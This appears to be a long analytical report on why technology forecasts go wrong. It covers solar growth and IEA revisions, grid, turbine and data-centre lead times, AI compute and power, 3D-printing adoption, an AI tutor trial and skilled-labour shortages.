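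In another part of the thesis, Wagenvoort and his co-authors studied how other technologies had grown. They collected 1,362 data series and kept 120, ranging from medieval monasteries to mobile phones. A single S-curve shape explained 93% of the variation once each technology had its own ceiling, speed and starting date. Growth was fastest at about 46% of the ceiling, slightly earlier than the 50% of a logistic curve. In tests on past data, forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling were typically within a factor of two of the actual outcome.

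These results are encouraging, but the collection includes only technologies that completed most of an S-curve, so it can't show how often promising technologies stall early, which forecasters worried about constraints need to know.

The solar forecast from this method is also extremely uncertain. Its median for 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice the world's total electricity generation in 2024, and its 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000. Current solar power could be anywhere from 0.3% to 14% of its eventual level.

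### Whether the agency has improved

In 2020 the agency expected the world to add 1,092 GW of renewables between 2022 and 2026. Two years later it expected 76% more (Gabbatiss 2022, *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*). Part of the increase was a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the policies that followed, which the agency could not have known about in 2020.

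The IEA's recent forecasts start from a much higher level, but annual additions still stay flat. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports the latest figure, 3,600 GW over the six years from 2026 to 2031. That averages 600 GW a year, almost the same as in 2024. Headlines can obscure this flatness. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that the agency expected solar generation to quadruple by 2030. Starting from about 1,600 GW at the end of 2023, seven years of flat 600 GW additions would multiply capacity by 3.6.

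This time a flat forecast may be right. In 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for renewables by 5%. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expected close to 600 GW of solar that year, with additions then slowing slightly until 2028. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports a dip in 2026 for renewables as a whole, but forecasts a surge from 2027 to 2031. Extending the 27% trend gives about 830 GW of solar for 2026, so the extrapolation that worked well for 2024 now looks too high.

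The IEA's reasons are also more specific than before. *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* gives two main ones. The United States is ending tax credits early and restricting projects on federal land, which cut the forecast for that country by almost half. China has replaced fixed prices for renewable power with auctions, which makes projects less profitable.

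The cut means that the agency's 2024 forecast was too high by its own later estimate. But 5% is small compared with the earlier errors, and one downward revision doesn't establish a tendency to err high. Some critics still think the agency's solar forecasts are too low, including one whose new book Hannam (2026) discusses in *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth*.

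### How an added constraint can make a forecast worse

When a model sets adoption at the lowest of several ceilings, errors in those ceilings don't cancel out. Suppose a forecaster adds five limits, none of which binds in reality, and each has an independent 20% chance of being set so low that it binds in the model. The chance that at least one binds in the model is 67% (1 − 0.8^5), and setting the others too high doesn't correct the forecast. Each extra limit therefore makes the forecast more likely to be too low.

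A limit set too low also keeps a model from showing the effect of its other inputs. In the US model that Koomey examined, even a high carbon tax could not increase wind power, so better estimates of costs or policies would not have improved the wind forecast.

Testing a proposed limit on past data can catch some of these mistakes. Koomey noticed that whatever kept the agency's projections flat took effect as soon as each projection began, although it had not slowed growth much until then. If a limit would have wrongly predicted that solar growth would stop in 2005, 2010 and 2015, a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect it to apply next year, such as the recent changes to US tax credits and Chinese pricing. Without such a reason, leaving the limit out would probably improve the forecast.

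## Complementary infrastructure: grids, chargers and data centres

Solar manufacturers got past their silicon shortage because other companies could build new silicon plants in two to three years. Many technologies depend on complementary infrastructure that takes longer to build. Electric cars need chargers and data centres need power lines, but carmakers and AI companies usually don't build these themselves. They can finish their cars or data centres on time and still have to wait for the chargers or power lines.

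### How lead times combine

The length of the wait depends on whether the different pieces of infrastructure can be built at the same time. Suppose a data centre takes 18 months to build and its grid connection takes four years. The site is ready in four years if the developer starts both at once, but it takes five and a half if lenders refuse to fund the building until the connection is complete.

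In parallel: T = max(t₁, t₂, …)

In sequence: T = t₁ + t₂ + …

If a grid connection takes four years and construction takes 18 months, halving the construction time would save nine months when the two happen in sequence and nothing when they happen in parallel. Reducing the connection time to one year would save three years in sequence but only two and a half in parallel, because construction would then take longer than the connection.

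Most data centre projects have some steps that happen one after another and others that happen at the same time. For example, a project might need a year for local approval, then four years for a grid connection while construction goes on, and then four months to install the chips. The total would be about five years and four months.

A project that depends on several pieces of infrastructure built in parallel is also more likely to be delayed than any one of them. If it needs four, and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four are is 66% (0.9^4).

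### Electric motors in factories

The economist Paul David used the electrification of American factories to explain why a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity. Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, but the newsletter Faster, Please! recounts David's finding that around 1900 only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power.

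In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, many owners kept the shafts but used electric motors to turn them in separate sections, with each section driving a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings, with machines in the order the work required. Owners could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that the shift from shafts to individual motors lasted from 1880 to 1930.

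David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. The old factories still worked, so replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity from large power stations also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, once utilities had built bigger plants and longer lines and had largely escaped regulation by individual towns. These two waits came partly one after the other, because few companies would design a factory around bought electricity before it was cheap.

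Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling that passes through 5% in 1900 and 50% in 1919 gives 82% for 1929, so a forecaster in 1919 could have predicted the spread of motors quite well.

Productivity would have been much harder to predict. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Half of factory power was already electric before growth sped up, so the share of electric power was a poor measure of how far owners had rebuilt their factories.

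Electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave companies another reason to reorganise. But output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, so electricity probably contributed.

### Electric cars and their chargers

From July 2017 to August 2018, the forecasting company Good Judgment and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran a public tournament on new vehicle technology. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions. Of the nine questions about electric vehicles (including hydrogen cars), only the one on battery cost resolved in favour of disruption.

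| Question | What most forecasters first expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average battery cost per kilowatt-hour, 2017 | $215–245 | $236 |
| US fast-charging stations, June 2018 | 2,400–3,100 | 2,318 |
| Chevrolet Bolts sold, January–June 2018 | 10,000–20,000 | 7,858 |
| Tesla Model 3s delivered by July 2018 | 50,000–200,000 | 28,386 |
| Hydrogen-powered Toyota Mirais sold or leased, January–June 2018 | 1,200–1,499 | 743 |

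Forecasters were right about battery cost from the start, but their first estimates of sales and charging stations were too high. They corrected most of these estimates as monthly data came in. Such corrections help with tracking a market but not with planning years ahead.

Kapoor and colleagues describe charging as a "chicken and egg" problem in which buyers wait for more chargers while charging companies wait for more electric cars. The number of fast-charging stations grew by only about 5% in the ten months the question was open. This kind of delay, unlike a long construction time, can last indefinitely unless someone is willing to build at a loss first.

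Not every disappointing result was due to chargers. Tesla had more than 400,000 reservations for the Model 3 but struggled to make the cars. Two of the eight unfavourable results concern deliveries of this model, so the score of eight to one makes the year look worse than it was.

Forecasters were too pessimistic about whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. They first put the chance at about 75%, then lowered it to 15%, citing legal liability and public mistrust. The question resolved as "yes" in March, but under generous terms, which included a programme for selected riders and allowed an employee in the car as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the general public only in 2020.

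A one-year window also made some results depend on small differences in timing. Forecasters correctly predicted that Tesla would not announce a Chinese factory before July 1, 2018, but it announced one in Shanghai on July 10. A year was too short to test much about chargers, because companies had probably planned most of the stations that opened by June 2018 before the tournament began. The United States now has several times as many charging stations as it did then.

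### Waits for grid connections and equipment

The developer of a new power plant has to apply for a grid connection, and the grid operator then studies whether its lines can carry the extra power. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) tracks these applications across the United States for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

New power plants typically wait about five years to connect to the grid. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had applied a median of 4.8 years earlier, down from 5.5. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the median wait at five years in 2025, compared with 20 months in 2005.

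These figures may overstate the wait for new applicants. A plant that opened in early 2026 had typically applied in 2021, before federal regulators reformed the process. The medians also leave out projects that never opened. The American Public Power Association reports that developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025, over half the capacity of all existing US power plants. The size of a queue is therefore a poor predictor of how much capacity developers will build.

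These queues are for power plants, so data centres, as customers, apply to utilities separately. A data centre can connect sooner where the grid has spare capacity. Otherwise, the developer may have to wait for a new plant, and the wait then depends partly on the plant's place in the queue.

Developers have 305 GW of gas plants in US interconnection queues, 66% more than at the end of 2024, according to Interconnection.fyi. These plants need turbines as well as grid connections. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). GE Vernova sells worldwide, but even if all of those turbines went to the United States, they would cover only 38% of the gas capacity in the queues.

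In 2025, large power transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and a site, typically took two to three years to be delivered. A developer who orders a transformer and a turbine together will probably wait longer for the turbine, so getting the transformer sooner would not speed up the project. For a data centre that connects where power is plentiful, the transformer may well take longest to arrive.

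High prices should encourage manufacturers to build more turbine factories, as they encouraged silicon producers to expand. But turbine makers have good reason to be careful, because they expanded during a boom around 2000, shortly before orders collapsed. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests that demand has already eased a little.

Forecasters find these delays hard to include. Livengood and Bistline's *Impacts of Technology Delays, Restrictions, and Constraints on Power Sector Decarbonization Pathways* notes that power sector models often diverge from actual construction for this reason, so it uses scenarios that cap how fast companies can build each kind of equipment. Such scenarios can show what a delay would change, but they don't estimate how likely the delay is.

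### What an AI data centre waits for

The building and the chips are usually the quicker parts of an AI data centre to put in place. The table's figure for chips is four months, the time between sale and use that Cottier and Bye (2026) assume for the Chinese company Huawei in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The building and transformer figures are rough.

| Part | Typical wait |
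|---|---|
| AI chips, from sale to use | 4 months |
| Building and cooling | 1–2 years |
| Large power transformer | 2–3 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | 4.8 years |
| Large gas turbine ordered in mid-2026 | About 5 years |

Most of this work can happen in parallel, but local approval usually has to come first, so any delay there adds to the total time. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 measures limiting or opposing data centres that passed and 13 favourable to them that failed. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments.

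Over half of the 41 data centre measures covered in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) were in Ohio. Seventeen ban data centres fully or partly, three impose six-month pauses, and nine were non-binding. Voters' concerns included water use, noise and pressure on local grids.

Seventeen local bans leave almost all of the country open, and a developer who loses one site can apply in another town. Moving still delays the project, because the approval process starts again. The bans may also affect more projects than bans in seventeen random places would, since residents tend to organise where a developer wants to build. A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

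### Horinger and Colossus 2

A site can also have plenty of power and still lack chips. Cottier and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, studied Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and worked out how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

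Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site has about 113,000 chips in use, equivalent in computing capacity to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common reference chip. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90% range for the Horinger estimate is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so the share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Cottier and Bye describe the country's energy as abundant. China's main shortage is chips, because US export controls restrict what Huawei can make and what China can buy. Huawei's 910C does about three quarters of the work of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer chips do two and a half times as much as the H100. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power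 as Nvidia. More electricity at Horinger would do little to close this gap, so power is not the binding constraint there.

### Whether power limits AI

Companies in the United States can buy Nvidia's best chips, and are more often held back by a lack of power. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power.

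Worldwide figures do not show a hard limit. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*).

Growth might still have been faster with more electricity. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate. Total capacity would then grow 16-fold over three years, compared with 36-fold if it grew 3.3-fold a year. The sales figures do not show whether electricity, chip production or money caused the slowdown.

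Companies can get around a slow grid connection by generating power on site, and they can afford to pay a lot for it because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and that its computers use 170 megawatts. Spread over five years, the capital cost is $1.28 billion a year. Electricity to run the computers constantly would cost about $89 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost of capital and electricity by less than 7%.

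A large turbine ordered now for on-site power may not arrive until 2031, but smaller turbines and engines are available sooner. In 2024, xAI used mobile gas turbines to open its first Colossus data centre before it had enough grid power, although residents objected to the pollution.

Companies can also build data centres where the grid has spare capacity. This works best for training AI models, which does not have to happen near users. But the region must also be willing to accept a data centre, and companies must be able to send their chips there legally, so its spare power may be less useful than it looks.

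More efficient models and chips use less energy for each task, but the savings may not keep up with growth in computing. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold each year while chips do 40% more work per unit of energy, power use grows about 2.4-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 1.4). More efficient models also make answers cheaper, which leads people to use AI more.

### Demand forecasts that may be too high

How scarce power will become depends on how many of the planned data centres are built. In 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, expected peak demand to rise from a record of about 85.5 GW to 209 GW by 2030, or about 20% a year. The consulting company Ascend Analytics expected it to reach only 119 GW, or about 7% a year.

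Energy-Storage.news' *ERCOT’s projected load growth ‘unrealistic and impossible’, Ascend Analytics says* (2025) explains that Ascend based its load growth forecast, which is lower than ERCOT's, on how fast companies could build new supply. Ascend did not argue that the customer demand in ERCOT's figure was imaginary. If that demand is real and Ascend is right about supply, a shortage of power will hold back data centres in Texas.

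Utilities may also overestimate demand itself. Giraldez and colleagues warn that utilities may count data centres twice, once in the general growth they predict from economic data and again in their list of known projects. Developers also apply in several places before choosing one. If each developer applies to three utilities for every site it builds, 90 GW of requests represents 30 GW of real demand.

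*The Power Sector’s New Constraint Isn’t Demand—It’s Everything Else*, an opinion piece in Power Magazine, takes the opposite view. It argues that forecasters are now confident about demand and that the uncertainty is over supply, particularly of equipment and experienced workers. Its main evidence is an International Energy Agency projection that world electricity demand will grow by 3.6% a year through 2030. That projection could be correct even if many utilities expect far too many data centres, because a data centre proposed in three places adds to world demand only once.

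Utilities can test how serious developers are by asking them to commit money. In 2025 AEP Ohio began requiring new data centres to pay for most of the power they requested, whether or not they used it. Requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the other 17 GW may have been real projects that moved to places with easier terms, but a forecast based on the original requests would have overstated AEP Ohio's demand by more than a factor of two.

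## 3D printing forecasts: user demand and the work around the machine

Forecasters of home 3D printing had to judge whether most people wanted a printer at all, as well as whether practical obstacles would stop those who did. A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from a digital design, and home models usually do this by melting plastic. Companies had used expensive versions since the 1980s, mainly for prototypes. In 2005 a group of hobbyists began sharing designs for cheap printers. The group's founder, Adrian Bowyer, estimates in Newsweek's *The 3-D Printing Bubble May Have Burst* that costs then fell by a factor of about 100. By 2015 many forecasters expected households to start making everyday goods themselves.

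### What forecasters expected

*5 predictions for technology in 2020* (2015) reports a well-known forecast by the research firm IDC that, by 2020, 3D printing would "enable" on-demand production for more than 10% of consumer purchases, and that buyers would fully customise over a third of those products. People often credit the forecast to the World Economic Forum because it republished the article, which was written by a communications director at the software company SAP. The Forum included a note that the views were not its own.

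The World Economic Forum's own figure was lower and later. For *Deep Shift* (2015), the Forum surveyed more than 800 executives and experts in information and communications technology, and about 81% expected 3D printers to make 5% of consumer products by 2025. The report's rationale was that anyone with a printer could make goods locally instead of going to a shop.

According to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *DIY manufacture to slash supply chains*, the think tank Future World described a scenario in which consumers would make a quarter of retail products at home by 2020, for 10–20% of the shop price. In May 2015 Jonathan Jaglom, chief executive of the 3D printer maker MakerBot, said he expected a 3D printer in every home within five to seven years.

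### What happened

MakerBot was already shrinking when Jaglom said this. The industrial printer company Stratasys had bought it for $403 million in 2013. Zaleski (2015), in *Stratasys CEO David Reis*, reports that MakerBot laid off a fifth of its staff and closed its three shops in April 2015, after first-quarter revenue fell 18% from a year earlier. It cut another fifth of its staff six months later. Malmgren, in *3D Printing The Void*, adds that MakerBot's sales halved from 2014 to 2015, and that it announced the closure of a new Brooklyn factory nine months after opening it.

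In December 2015, 3D Systems stopped making its $999 home printer and left the consumer market. Its shares had fallen more than 92% since January 2014, and Stratasys's had fallen more than 86%. The failure of home printing probably explains only part of the decline. Worldwide sales in 2014 were $1.12 billion for industrial printers and $173 million for desktop ones (Zaleski, 2015, *Big 3D Printing Firm Plans Major Retreat*), so investors had probably overpaid for the industrial business too.

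The forecasts for consumer products also failed. In *My Prediction for Technology in 2020?*, Lavenda judged the 10% forecast unlikely to come true within a few years. After 2020, the bank ING still treated a 5% share of manufacturing for 3D printing as a future development. *World Economic Forum Predicts Mass 3D Printing within 10 Years* describes a later Forum paper with a new ten-year horizon.

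Spending on printing materials gives a rough idea of how much people make at home. A Chinese business report, 财联社's *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026), puts worldwide sales of materials for consumer printers at $1.3 billion in 2025. If each dollar of material became $10 of goods, the total would be $13 billion. Consumers spend well over $10 trillion a year on goods, so home printing's share would be about 0.1% at most. This estimate leaves out consumer products that companies make on industrial printers, but those would have to be worth nearly 40 times as much for the combined share to reach 5%.

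### The steps the printer leaves to its owner

A household that prints an object instead of buying it has to get through several steps, and the printer does only one of them.

The owner of a 3D printer first needs a reason to want the objects it makes. Deloitte's *3D printing is a revolution*, a prediction for 2015, pointed out that few useful household products consist only of weak plastic. Tim Caffrey of the consulting firm Wohlers Associates joked to Newsweek that people get bored after printing enough lime-green Yoda heads, and many owners abandoned their printers after making a few things.

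The owner then needs a design file. Websites offered free ones for toys and ornaments, but to replace a knob on a particular dishwasher, the owner might have to measure the old knob and draw a new one in design software. As The Ringer (2017) noted, most people don't have this skill and may not want to learn it.

Setting up the machine also took skill. According to Deloitte, an object did not form properly if the heated plate under it was one or two degrees too cold, and could stick if the plate was a degree too hot. Deloitte cited a forecast that only 10% of home printers under $1,000 would work straight out of the box by 2016. Make Mode, a professional design studio, told Newsweek that its $2,500 and $3,000 printers broke down constantly, so it replaced them with machines costing $22,000 and $65,000.

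Material was a harder limit, because most home printers could use only one or two plastics. Even a perfect print might be too weak for the job or melt near heat. Small objects could take many hours to print, and most needed finishing, such as trimming and sanding. A printed object also had to compete on price with a mass-produced version.

The forecast of 10% of purchases was ambitious because it depended on six conditions: a reason, a file, a working machine, a suitable material, finishing and a good price. If these were independent and equally likely, each would have to hold for about 68% of purchases (0.68^6 ≈ 0.10). In practice they overlap, since someone who can draw a design can often adjust a printer too. But the strictest condition still limits the total. If only 5% of purchases are things a home printer could make from its plastics, the share can't exceed 5%, however easy the other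 steps become.

### Why a cheaper printer changed little

Falling printer prices were a main reason for the optimism, but they reduce only one part of an object's cost. If printing accounts for a share s of the cost, and its cost falls to a fraction f of what it was:

New cost ÷ old cost = 1 − s × (1 − f)

If printing accounts for 40% of an object's cost and the cost of printing falls to a tenth, the object costs 64% of what it did (1 − 0.4 × 0.9). Even if printing were free, the object would cost 60% of the original amount.

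Plastic and the owner's time also add to the cost of a printed object. If an owner makes 250 objects on a $1,000 printer, the machine adds $4 to the cost of each. Each object also uses 50 grams of plastic, which costs $2.40 at MakerBot's 2013 price of $48 a kilogram, as reported in strategy+business' *A Skeptic’s Guide to 3D Printing*. If the owner spends 15 minutes on each object, at an assumed $14.40 an hour, that adds $3.60. The total is $10 per object, and a $100 printer would reduce it to $6.40.

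| Objects made before the printer is replaced | Cost of each, $1,000 printer | Cost of each, $100 printer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $56.00 | $11.00 |
| 100 | $16.00 | $7.00 |
| 250 | $10.00 | $6.40 |
| 1,000 | $7.00 | $6.10 |

A cheaper printer helps occasional users most, but they still pay $11 for something a shop might sell for $3. Future World's scenario looks implausible on these numbers, because an object that sells for $10 would have to cost $1–2 to print, which is less than the plastic alone costs.

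A hobbyist who enjoys the work would leave out the $3.60, or even count the time as a benefit. Enthusiasts bought printers partly for the work that put other people off, which helps explain why early sales to them were a poor guide to demand from everyone else.

### Forecasters who were right in advance

The *Skeptic's Guide* (2013), by business-school professors Tim Laseter and Jeremy Hutchison-Krupat, applied a few standard tests to 3D printing. It started with the learning curve, which measures how much costs fall each time cumulative production doubles, and considered how quickly those doublings would occur. The cost of a transistor on a chip had fallen by 43% with each doubling, and doublings took 1.2 years. The cost of a gas cooker fell by 32% per doubling, but cumulative production doubled only once between 1947 and 1967. Over 20 years, these rates make a transistor more than 10,000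 times cheaper and a cooker about a third cheaper. Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat expected printer costs to fall more like those of cookers, because motors and casings were already mature products and few households would need several printers.

They also compared home printing with a factory. A moulding plant buys plastic in tanker loads at a fraction of the price per kilogram of a spool, so a cheaper printer could never make up the whole difference in cost. They concluded that home printing was a nice hobby but not a practical alternative to mass production.

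They were right about household goods but too cautious about printer sales. The Forum's *Deep Shift* put shipments of all 3D printers at almost 133,000 in 2014. By 2024, shipments of consumer printers alone had reached 4.1 million, according to FT中文网's *Creality builds up three-dimensional IPO with low-cost 3D printer story*. Shipments therefore grew about 41% a year, doubling every two years, which is slower than the growth for chips but much faster than for cookers.

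Deloitte avoided this mistake by forecasting printer sales separately from printer use. It predicted that consumers would probably buy most of the printers sold in 2015, while businesses would account for more than 95% of all printed objects and 99% of their economic value. It compared a home printer to a power drill, which people own but rarely use.

Deloitte was less accurate about ownership. It thought 10–20% of homes might have a printer, or want one, by 2020. Cheng reports in *Creality's Hong Kong listing bid lays bare its retreat* that the Chinese company Creality shipped 4.4 million printers from 2020 to 2024, or 27.9% of the market, which implies a total of about 16 million. Even if each had gone to a different Western home, only about 3% of the 480 million Western households counted by Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat would have received one.

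Both sets of sceptics could cite problems that users already had. The solar forecasters who kept predicting flat growth relied on limits that had not yet slowed sales much.

### Where printing did spread

Printing has a large advantage when a manufacturer needs only a few copies. Moulding requires a mould for each design, while BCG's *Get Ready for Industrialized Additive Manufacturing* explains that a printed one-off costs about the same as a part made in high volume. If a mould costs T, each moulded copy costs v and each printed copy costs p, printing is cheaper for runs of fewer than:

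n = T / (p − v)

If a mould costs $10,000, each moulded copy costs 50 cents and each printed copy costs $10, printing is cheaper only for runs of up to about 1,050 copies. Most household goods sell in far larger numbers.

A hearing-aid shell has to fit one person's ear, so each one is made as a single copy. Deloitte estimated in early 2015 that more than 15 million printed hearing aids were in use. Patients already needed the product, a scan of an ear mould supplied the design file, and trained staff ran the printers and finished the shells. The shell only needed to be a small piece of plastic, and its cost mattered little because the whole device was expensive.

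Dental work shows that 3D printing isn't always the best way to make customised products. Deloitte found that in many cases printers alone made only 15–20% of finished dental copings, the thin caps under crowns, although industry enthusiasts said that virtually all copings came from 3D printers. Dental laboratories still cut almost all permanent teeth from solid blocks, which was faster, cheaper and gave better results.

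In aerospace, buyers pay for performance. McKinsey's *Additive manufacturing* describes a printed jet-engine fuel nozzle that was 25% lighter and lasted five times as long. In the World Economic Forum's *How 3D printing will disrupt manufacturing* (2015), General Electric's chief economist forecast that the company's aviation division would print more than 100,000 parts by 2020. The company shipped its 100,000th printed fuel nozzle in 2021, so the forecast was at most about a year too early. General Electric's forecast was easier to make than IDC's because it covered the company's own production, for engines that airlines had already ordered.

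Industrial users also needed more than a printer. McKinsey lists a worldwide shortage of people who know how to design parts for printing. At a 2013 conference on spare parts where Deloitte's lead author spoke, about 30 of the companies in the room owned metal printers, but none admitted to having printed a spare part.

### Easier printers and a second boom

Consumer printing has recovered strongly since 2022. China, where most consumer printers come from, exported 3.62 million 3D printers in the first half of 2026, 90% more than a year earlier.

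Lower prices don't explain all of this. A start-up was offering a $247 home printer in 2013, and Creality's best-selling model on one large Chinese shopping site costs about $275 today. Cheng attributes the change largely to Bambu Lab, which launched a faster and easier printer in May 2022 and sold 1.2 million machines in 2024. Creality, which had led the market with cheap machines, lost ground to Bambu Lab's more convenient ones. Between 2022 and 2025, Creality's average price rose from $189 to $348 while its unit sales fell from 842,000 to 742,000. Several people in the industry told Cailian Press (财联社) that falling prices mattered, and they may be right about first-time buyers in China.

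Bambu Lab told a news service that users once struggled to set up the machine, design objects and choose the settings. Newer printers level themselves and detect faults. Bambu Lab's website has nearly three million ready-made designs, and the company spends hundreds of millions of yuan a year supporting their designers. Sales grew when these steps became easier, so some of what looked like a lack of interest in 2015 was frustration with the machines. The sceptics also underestimated how many people would enjoy printing toys and flowerpots.

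The new sales figures still overstate household use because some buyers are "print farms", businesses that run many consumer printers at once. China has several thousand print farms, with about 300,000 machines in total.

Many home printers also seem to be idle. An industry source told 财联社 that a printer uses materials worth roughly its own price each year. The industry sold about 21 million consumer printers from 2020 to 2025, assuming shipments grew in 2025 by 26%, the rate that 中财网's *AI重塑3D打印竞争格局 创想三维软件生态加速变现* (2026) reports for entry-level models. The $1.3 billion of materials therefore works out to about $60 per printer, far less than most of them cost. Some owners have probably thrown their printers out, but even if only half are left, the figure is about $120.

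Forecasters are optimistic again. Creality cites a projection that yearly shipments will reach 13.4 million by 2029, and growth of 39% in early 2026 was faster than the projection requires. Creality's founder talked about household penetration before the company's stock market listing this year, and 3D Printing Industry's *Oversubscribed Creality IPO raises $177M* (2026) reports that investors applied for 3,829 times the shares on offer to the public. The sales forecast may well be right, but it doesn't show how much people will print.

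### An AI tutor that students seldom used

Software can go unused in the same way, even when it is free and already on the screen. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints without giving away answers, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Khanmigo is part of Khan Academy, a website for practising school subjects. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued with their usual lessons, which often included other maths software.

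The trial removed most of the usual obstacles. Students paid nothing, had time set aside and had a teacher in the room. Message records from the second year show how they used the tutor:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Students who messaged the tutor at least once | 96% |
| Practice days on which the median student messaged it | About a third |
| Exercise sessions with a mistake in which the median student messaged it | 17% |
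| Messages containing a maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |

Adoption of the tutor would look almost complete to a forecaster who counted everyone who had tried it, but it was low when measured by requests for help after a mistake.

Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, a small gain similar to what earlier research found for Khan Academy without the AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers the estimate of 0.14 for students who took part for a full year. That figure is relevant to schools deciding whether to buy the whole programme, but it doesn't show that the tutor caused the gain.

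Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for keen students but that most students don't use it that way. These students had fallen behind in maths, so stronger students might have asked for more help. When Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, the share of sessions in which students sent a message stayed about the same.

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement appears to be the binding constraint. That can be true only if more use produces more learning, and the evidence for this is still weak. In a smaller experiment in the same district, they varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether those students had to use it after a mistake. Help from the AI made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

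## Labour: the people needed to build, run and check new technology

Khanmigo, the AI tutor in the Tennessee trial, still needed a teacher in the room. Most automated products depend on workers whom forecasters can easily leave out. Some build and install the technology, some keep it running, and others do or check the parts of a job that the machine doesn't do. The number of workers needed depends on different factors for each group.

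| Work | What it grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Building and installing | New capacity added each year | Electricians wiring data centres |
| Keeping a system running | How much people use it | Remote helpers for robotaxis |
| Doing or checking the rest of the job | How much the machine produces | Programmers fixing flaws that AI finds |

If companies add 5 gigawatts of data centres every year, the same construction crews can keep doing the work. If they add 5 gigawatts one year, 10 the next and 20 the year after, they need about twice as many workers each year as the year before. A shortage of builders therefore limits how quickly deployment of a technology can accelerate more than how large that deployment can eventually become.

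### Electricians and line workers

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in September 2025 that AI would require 74,000 to 140,000 additional skilled trade workers in the United States by 2030. It also found too few apprenticeships and instructors, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Constraints to Growth Across Exponential Technologies*. The country has roughly 800,000 electricians, so even if all the extra workers were electricians, the high estimate would require about a sixth more of them.

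An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, and training to work on power lines takes three or four. Someone who starts an electrician's apprenticeship in January 2027 will qualify in 2031 at the earliest. Apprentices do useful work long before that, but they need supervision from experienced electricians, who are in short supply.

Suppose a region has 10,000 electricians, loses 4% of them each year to retirement and other jobs, and trains 500 new ones. Its workforce grows by 100 in the first year, or 1%. If it doubles its intake of apprentices today, the extra apprentices won't qualify for at least four years, after which growth rises to nearly 6% a year. A forecaster who assumes that higher wages will quickly produce more electricians will overestimate growth in the first four years and may underestimate it afterwards.

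National wages don't suggest an extreme shortage of electricians or line workers. The median US electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024, a quarter more than the median worker. Line workers earned about $93,000. These figures are two years old, though, and pay around large data centre projects could be much higher than the national medians.

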